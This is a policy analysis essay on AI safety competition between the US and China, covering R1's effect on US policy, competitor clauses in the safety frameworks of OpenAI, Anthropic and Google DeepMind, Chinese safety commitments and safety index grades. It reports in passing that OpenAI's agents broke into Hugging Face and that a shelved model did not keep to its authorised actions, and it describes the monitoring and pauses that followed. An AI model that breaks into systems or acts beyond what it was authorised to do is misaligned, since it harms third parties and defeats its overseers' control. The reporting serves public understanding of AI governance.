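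R1 strengthened the case for an agreement but made one harder to design. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips in about two months, and inspectors would struggle to find every cluster of that size. The clusters of millions of chips that Amodei expected would be easier to find, so an agreement covering only the largest models would be easier to check than one covering anything as capable as R1. Neither agreement could undo R1's open release. China might also have its own reason to refuse, since a country that thinks it is catching up has little to gain from locking in its current position.

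The idea gained some ground later. Sacks spoke in May 2026 of possible common ground with China, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for sharing news of AI incidents. But the channel commits neither side to slowing down, and the agreement came 20 months after R1, following many other developments in AI, so it is hard to credit DeepSeek with it.

### Did R1 cause the turn against restraint?

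The timing makes it unlikely that R1 caused the change in US policy. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before share prices fell. He was keeping a campaign promise, as the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* notes. On 23 January he signed a new order on American AI dominance, and the July plan was a response to that order, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The $500 billion Stargate project to build data centres for OpenAI also came before the fall in share prices.

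The Paris summit had changed direction too. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about AI safety. The French hosts called theirs an "Action" summit and emphasised innovation, investment and wider access, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Vance was much blunter than President Macron but endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity.

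Even those who cited DeepSeek mostly used it to support what they already wanted. Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made. OpenAI drew most of its proposals from an Economic Blueprint it had first published a week before R1. Amodei began his essay by recalling that he had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. But R1 did give all of them a vivid example. After January 2025, a US official who warned that China was months behind could point to a free app on American phones instead of just making a forecast. That probably made it harder to argue publicly for restraint, although nobody can say by how much.

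### How R1 looks in late 2026

Sacks estimated a longer US lead over China in June 2026 than he had in January 2025. Both estimates are rough and may not measure the same thing, but neither suggests that China was about to overtake the US. Almost two years after R1's release, Chinese developers are still releasing strong models but have not taken the lead.

Amodei had argued that because companies had only just begun to train models to reason, the training was still cheap, and several developers with a good base model could reach similar results. He called this a temporary "crossover point" that would end as spending rose. He was right that matching o1 did not put DeepSeek on course to pass OpenAI, but Chinese companies have kept competing, with models good enough to attract US businesses.

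The argument for deregulation stayed the same as the gap changed. In January 2026, Sacks told an interviewer, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). States were then considering what he said were 1,200 different AI laws. Sacks could argue that the United States stayed ahead because Trump removed the rules that had held it back, but the US was ahead before Trump took office, and chip controls and much larger US investment would also have helped.

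## Do Western promises depend on what rivals do?

Some Western promises do depend on rivals. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each contain something like a competitor clause, a passage that lets a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. None of these passages mentions China, so a careless release by xAI or Meta would count as much as one by DeepSeek. But when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, neither waited for a competitor to do the same.

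### OpenAI's clause

The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower the safeguards it requires for a capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back this up.

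The clause rests on marginal risk, the risk one company adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download a model that writes attack code, a second such model adds less harm. Like leakage, this reasoning applies much better to misuse than to misalignment, because a break-in by OpenAI's agents is no less harmful if a rival's agents have broken in elsewhere. The clause does not distinguish between the two, although the condition about overall risk should rule out most relaxation of safeguards against misalignment.

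That condition has to provide most of the restraint. Users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any precaution would be "more protective." Confirming what a rival has done is harder if the rival keeps its model on its own servers. Outsiders can test whether such a model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot see how well the company monitors it or guards its weights.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is a routine part of the assessment, and the three conditions do not apply to it. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI announcing any adjustment, though the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

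The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's August 2026 outline of its planned rewrite covers safeguards during training but does not specify whether the clause will stay.

### Anthropic's reversed order

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers made no similar commitments, but many readers took it as a promise to pause alone if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

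OpenAI may relax a safety requirement if a rival is careless. Anthropic now promises to delay its most advanced models only in certain circumstances. Its promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress through their use in AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,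 Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt it but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and has weak safeguards. Not all competitors are careful, so Anthropic's promise to match them does not apply. Whether Anthropic must still delay as the leader depends on what "soon" means, which the policy does not define. If six months counts as soon, Anthropic has not promised to delay. US officials describe roughly this situation, although a careless American competitor would also release Anthropic from its promise.

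Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on its models. If it believes that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve a report themselves, but if the argument about others' risks plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial stake in the company, must approve it. These rules are more detailed than OpenAI's, but they don't require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival it cites.

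Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). The text of version 3.4, from July, does not change the three promises about competitors.

A rival that stays outside safety agreements can also be a reason for more restraint. Anthropic recommends that companies with highly capable models secure them against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. By this reasoning, China's absence makes Anthropic less willing to promise a pause but strengthens the case for expensive security.

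### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version), Google considers other companies' models whenever it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The framework has no separate clause that a rival's behaviour can trigger. If a public model from another company is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. It may also protect model weights less strictly than the framework recommends, if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models.

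Google treats misuse and misalignment differently, as the logic of marginal risk suggests it should. For misuse, Google's listed factors include the capabilities and safeguards of other available models. The lists for models that might undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research omit these, apart from the comparison of security levels. But the lists only give examples, so Google's reviewers could consider competitors there too.

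Google promises less disclosure than the other two companies. It aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the disclosure section of its framework contains no promise to tell the public when a rival's weak safeguards have influenced a decision. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

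Google's framework also contains a version of the argument about China that applies to companies. Google writes that its adoption of some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It applies this particularly to security. For models that could do the work of any of its teams of AI researchers, it recommends SL4, RAND's second-highest security level, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Google makes this claim only about certain measures, and does not say that testing its own models is pointless if others don't test theirs.

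### Should a safety promise have conditions?

Anthropic justifies its conditions as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

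Honesty is another reason for a company to state the conditions on its promises beforehand. A company that makes an absolute promise it expects to abandon under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it, including governments that may see less need for a law. But outsiders can hold a company to its conditions only if they can tell when these have been met, and Anthropic's "significant lead" is hard to define precisely. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies.

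The main objection is that every company may end up lowering its safeguards towards those of the least careful one. Suppose safeguards could be graded from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a competitor releases an equally capable model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than that competitor. Google would then have two less protected models to compare with its own, and Anthropic could cite all three companies in its next risk report. The requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is supposed to prevent this, but it may fail if each company adds an amount of risk that looks negligible on its own.

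Conditional promises can also encourage competitors to be careful. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful, since they can be more confident that Anthropic won't undercut them. That only works if companies can check one another's claims. When a competitor is in another country under a hostile government, checking probably requires outside inspectors or an agreement between states.

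The Seoul commitments have no such conditions, but they let each company set its own thresholds. A company can therefore weaken its promise to stop, without openly breaking it, by counting only the risk it adds to the existing total.

### What the companies did in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of how the companies behave when stopping sets them back. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company barred its frontier models from research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one.

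It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune, 2026). Many tasks involving Astra had to wait until they met stricter security requirements, and safety research moved to the new systems first.

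Before restarting, OpenAI put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, isolated code written by its models, and expanded its monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first said it could not rule out the Critical level.

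The wider halt came in September, after more trouble with OpenAI's agents. It lasted 11 days and covered training, testing and tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, so it did not withdraw from dangerous cyber capabilities altogether.

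Anthropic slowed down too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI did not make its pauses conditional on anyone else's. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters there was great urgency to improve safeguards and prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, Axios reported. He treated competitors' progress as a reason for more safety work. OpenAI's written framework also seems to have mattered. It required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI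 did so.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back alone, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, but it measured the pauses in days or weeks. Its own agents had also just attacked another company, so carrying on unchanged would have invited lawsuits and new regulation. Stopping for six months while a competitor took its customers would be much harder, and the competitor clauses leave companies free not to do so.

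### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, can be read as an attempt to make restraint depend less on any one company's willingness to go first. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

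Each step needs the consent of more parties than the last. A company can admit evaluators by itself, but coordination requires its US competitors and the government waiver that Amodei requested, and global cooperation requires China. His requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation fit this plan because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, even without an agreement with China. In Amodei's plan, China's absence limits how long a slowdown can last but does not rule one out.

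Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host evaluators, which could make conditional promises more useful. If the evaluators can confirm that both companies are keeping to a standard, each has less reason to suspect the other of cheating. Neither company promised to slow down by agreeing to host them.

The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The reported terms do not limit the pace of AI development, but they suggest that an administration firmly opposed to a slowdown is willing to ask American companies for audits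 and controls without first getting the same from Chinese ones.

### What the law adds

A company that rewrites its own safety policy because a competitor has been careless is still bound by the law. Laws in California and the European Union already apply to frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 gives limited protection because each developer decides what goes into the safety framework it must follow. The developer may also weaken that framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A clause that lets a developer loosen its safeguards in response to competitors can therefore be legal. The law mainly stops companies from quietly ignoring their own rules, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company like OpenAI. New York's law also focuses on published safety procedures and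 incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as explain how they handle them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. These duties apply to anyone who places such a model on the European market, including Chinese companies, and they still apply if a rival breaks them.

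OpenAI says its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, says the framework explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI would still have to follow those rules if it used the competitor clause in its *Preparedness Framework*.

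However, a cheap Chinese model can come close to the frontier without automatically falling under the strictest European duties. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and DeepSeek's V3 took less than a third of that. The European Commission can still individually designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times the EU's.

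Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025). This obliges them to keep up with the best practice in the industry, whereas the competitor clauses let them use the weakest as a reference point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories at that time. Companies that have not signed are still bound by the Act but must demonstrate compliance another way.

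## What have Chinese developers signed?

Most large Chinese developers have made safety commitments, though opponents of Western restraint often assume they have made none. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and 17, including those three, signed a domestic counterpart, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the domestic ones do not require a company to hold back a model it cannot make safe. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also promised to publish safety frameworks, but do not seem to have done so.

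### Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, then the third-largest supplier of language models to Chinese businesses, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories in May 2024. In the UK government announcement, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it "imperative" to develop safety measures that align AI with human values. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit because they thought an international arrangement would need them. He does not explain why those companies stayed out, but he doubts that they simply lacked interest.

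On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to the list, bringing the total to 20, MLex reported. Two were American, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, and two were Chinese, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, as well as models for text, images and sound. 01.AI is an open-weight developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive. The deadline for publishing a safety framework was three days later, too soon to expect the four companies to meet it.

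The list still lacks several of China's strongest developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

US policy has made it harder to work with Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign. In January 2025, eight months after the Seoul summit, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so US organisations need a licence to sell or transfer technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the problem for the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory that the US listed in March 2025. The rules permit non-commercial contact, but because AI is so technical, it is not entirely clear what experts may discuss, and some will avoid contact. An American evaluator who wanted to help Zhipu test a model for dangerous abilities would have the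 same worry.

This effect is easy to exaggerate. MiniMax and 01.AI signed a few weeks after Zhipu's listing, so it did not deter them. Nor has the listing stopped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from evaluating one of Zhipu's recent models. Zhipu also needs no American technology to write a safety framework and publish it on its website. The listing probably does more to discourage closer cooperation, such as shared tests or visits by outside evaluators, which would be needed to check whether a company keeps its promises.

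### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of promises drawn up through the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The alliance's secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The English text of the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories under their registered names, so some well-known companies are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax, and Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud computing arm. Zhipu, 01.AI, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also signed, along with two state-owned telecoms groups and several older AI companies. Moonshot AI is not on the list, which covers only the first companies to sign.

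The companies make six commitments. They will appoint a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team and manage risk throughout a model's development and use. They will have experts attack each model to find weaknesses before releasing or updating it. They will protect training data against poisoning (tampering intended to corrupt the model) and encrypt the data they handle for customers. They will test their computing infrastructure for security holes and prepare a response to incidents. They will tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and risks. They will carry out safety research, including on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

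Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired this text, because some of the wording is identical. Like them, it is voluntary and contains no penalty. The following table compares the main provisions, using AGORA's copy of the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with specific tests for large ones |
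| Responsibility | Assigned roles and enough resources | A designated leader and a specialist team |
| Testing | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before each release or update |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| If the risk stays too high | No development or release | No specific promise |
| Security | Controls on unreleased model weights | Protection of data and infrastructure; no mention of weights |
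| Open-weight release | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Publication | A safety framework, and reports on carrying it out | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks |

The most important difference is what a company must do when a test goes badly. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A Seoul signatory should already have decided whether that risk is intolerable. If it is, the company must not release the model unless it can reduce the risk sufficiently. A company that has signed only the Chinese text must identify the risk, have some process for reducing it and warn the public, but it could still release the model without breaking an explicit promise.

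A "risk baseline" might work like a threshold if a company defined it strictly, for instance by requiring a model to refuse a certain share of dangerous requests. But the signatories do not have to publish their baselines, explain how they chose them or say what happens if a model falls short. The English text also describes the baselines as "realistic", but the Chinese wording, in a July 2025 version, is looser and describes baselines that suit the company's practical needs.

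The testing also differs. The Seoul text is about severe risks, whereas the Chinese commitments prioritize testing a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of that testing thoroughly without checking whether the model helps people make weapons.

In other respects the Chinese text is broader. It applies to companies well behind the frontier, which the Seoul commitments may not cover, and it is the only one that mentions open-source releases. But it does not define "appropriate safety measures", and detail would be especially useful for open-source releases because nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

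Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to signal support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that firm red lines might have looked too restrictive. That is plausible, but Chinese institutions are not opposed to thresholds in principle. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. In its founding document, it called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Zeng Yi, one of the network's leading figures, had welcomed the Seoul commitments and described risk thresholds as central to making frontier AI safer.

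The Chinese promises may also count for more than their wording suggests, because a ministry backs the organisations that collected them. Singer notes that AIIA working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of national rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA pledge therefore has reason to think the pledge may become compulsory. The Seoul signatories promised more, but nobody is responsible for holding them to their promises.

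### What happened after December 2024

CAICT followed up with its signatories, asking them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, took these requests as a sign that CAICT was serious and called the commitments the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on the subject.

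In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly disclosed through a CAICT website what they had done. These disclosures give outsiders something to hold a company to, but they are the companies' own accounts. Later that month, CAICT still listed testing and verification among its next steps.

It announced those plans on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it also presented a revised text with several other members of CnAISDA. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven commitments instead of six. The new one covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing and reducing risk. The revised sixth commitment adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, which brings the text somewhat closer to Western safety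 frameworks. But the revised text no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing misalignment. It still has no threshold for intolerable risk and no promise to withhold a model.

Observers disagree about whether the July document was a second round of commitments that companies could join or refuse. AI Frontiers treats it as one and describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent". It would be worrying if DeepSeek had signed in December and then declined in July, after R1 had made it famous. Others read the document as AIIA's plan for future work, in which case companies had nothing to sign yet.

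The published document fits the second reading better, though not perfectly. It consists of promises and does not look much like a work plan, but it presents them as an initiative by the members of CnAISDA. The founding members on Concordia AI's list are universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, with no commercial AI developers among them. The document names no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is no more revealing than Alibaba's or Tencent's. CAICT's announcement refers to working with "the signatory companies", which most naturally means those that signed in 2024. AI Frontiers may have had other information about who took part, but it gives no list. On this evidence, DeepSeek has not withdrawn from any commitment.

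In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. AIIA led this effort too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the commitments as background to OpenClaw, an agent program whose rapid spread in China prompted security warnings from several government bodies. The newsletter gives the number of signatories but not their names, so readers can't tell from it how many train frontier models. AIIA was already working on agents before they became a national concern, which suggests that it kept adding to its voluntary commitments after 2024.

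On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, all of which go beyond what the 2024 commitments specify. The benchmark could become a way to check the quality of the signatories' testing, but it has not yet done so, partly because the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of these risks. CAICT has also usually published its results without naming the models. That may make companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers and foreign governments from learning which models did badly.

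### Who has published a safety framework?

Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them Seoul signatories. They are nine of the 11 American signatories (all but IBM and Inflection AI), Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are not on METR's list.

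Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China had kept the promise to publish a framework, and none of the three from China had. In 2025, AI Frontiers likewise described compliance as patchy worldwide and absent among the Chinese companies. Three companies are too few to support a general claim about China, and Mistral, a Western company, had not published a framework either. But all five leading US developers have, and the comparison with them matters most for the argument about restraint.

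A published framework may still be weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) points out that xAI's framework lets the expected benefits of releasing a model outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals, so a bad test result may not stop a release. By the summer of 2026 all five companies had published fuller versions, as deadlines under US and EU law approached. But the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The gap between Western and Chinese promises has therefore narrowed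 a little, mainly because Western companies now promise less.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published conflicting entries about Zhipu, now Z.ai. One table listed the company as having published a framework that it was still putting into practice. Another table in the same edition recorded that the institute could find no public framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The first entry probably came from Z.ai itself. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists Zhipu as one of three companies that answered the institute's survey earlier that year, and "Published & Implementation in progress" was one of the available answers. Z.ai may have meant its general safety policies. Neither METR nor the institute's own researchers found a Z.ai framework of the kind described in the Seoul text.

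Z.ai had a good opportunity to clarify this in March 2026, when its board approved the company's first sustainability report. It had listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes an ethics committee that must approve models before development and again before launch. An internal team attacks the models to find weaknesses, and their output is screened against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The company also aims to stop people from using its models for cyber attacks. These measures require money and staff time, so Z.ai does practise some restraint.

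The report also sets out "red lines", but they concern what customers may do. For example, Z.ai prohibits the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that infringes on citizens' privacy. A Seoul threshold concerns what the model can do, whatever the customer intends. Z.ai does not name any ability that would lead it to withhold a model, mention its Seoul signature, or describe any tests for help with biological weapons. The ethics committee might refuse a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot tell what standard it applies.

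This omission does not prove that Z.ai has no frontier safety framework. Z.ai wrote the report to meet Hong Kong stock exchange rules, which cover matters such as emissions, labour, product recalls and privacy, but not dangerous AI capabilities. However, Z.ai discussed AI ethics in considerable detail and included matters as minor as what it had done about the smell of leftover dinners in its offices. It would probably have mentioned a frontier safety framework if it had one.

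Z.ai could argue from the Seoul text that it has nothing to write a framework for until it reaches the frontier. IBM and Samsung could say the same with more justification, because Z.ai tells its investors that GLM-4.7, its flagship model of December 2025, ranked fourth in the world on LMArena, a website where users vote on the answers of competing models.

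## How do Chinese developers' safety practices compare?

Chinese developers publish less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and government tests have found several of their models easy to misuse. They do nearly as well as Meta, xAI and Mistral, and better on some measures. The biggest practical difference is that most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. Between August and November 2026, several became more cautious about this, delaying, weakening or withholding models that were good at hacking.

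### Grades for nine companies

For the Summer 2026 edition of its twice-yearly index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence was public, such as model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also surveyed the companies, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points). Each expert graded only domains close to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

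| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
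| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The table omits governance and existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). The Chinese companies scored D- or F in both, but so did xAI and Mistral.

DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France all failed overall. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI. The clearest gap is between the top three companies and the other six, which include two from the United States and one from France.

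All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, their worst category, which covers whether a developer tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test it too. They did best in current harms, which depends largely on public safety benchmarks but also covers matters such as privacy, past incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI in that category. So the Chinese companies look stronger where outsiders can measure the model themselves than where the grade depends on what the companies disclose about their testing.

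That could mean they test little, or that they test but don't publish the results. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Some of its indicators also suit Western companies better, such as those that give credit for signing the EU's code, reporting to a G7 scheme and publishing a whistleblowing policy. English-speaking reviewers can find less about a company that reports in Chinese to CAICT or a regulator. The institute tried to limit the bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, and one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing.

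The effect of disclosure on the scores is hard to measure. Information sharing makes up only a sixth of the total, so if Z.ai had earned Anthropic's B+ there, its overall score would have risen by about 0.4 points, almost to Meta's level. But missing documents also lower the grades in other domains, so the effect is probably larger, though it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Z.ai and Anthropic. The institute says in its recommendations that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflect Chinese regulation, and that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

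### Who tests the models?

Chinese developers publish test results, though mostly about what their models can do. Z.ai's model card for its August 2026 flagship, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 benchmarks. Three measure hacking ability, and Z.ai warns on the same page that this ability grew "faster than we expected". The card has no results on how often the model refuses harmful requests or how well it withstands jailbreaks. OpenAI published both kinds of result for Astra.

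A developer can also choose the benchmarks that suit it. In its technical report on V4, DeepSeek presented the model as competitive with the best US ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, chose its benchmarks in advance, and the V4 models did worse on some reasoning and agent tests that DeepSeek had not reported. US developers are also tempted to choose favourable benchmarks, so outside tests are useful.

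CAICT is the most regular outside tester in China. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, reports that CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks. CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model, which it left unnamed as usual, gave harmful answers three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

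Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has gone further than CAICT in defining how much risk is too much. With Concordia AI it published a risk management framework in 2025 that resembles the Western safety frameworks. The laboratory tests models for seven dangers:

- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research without human control
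- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

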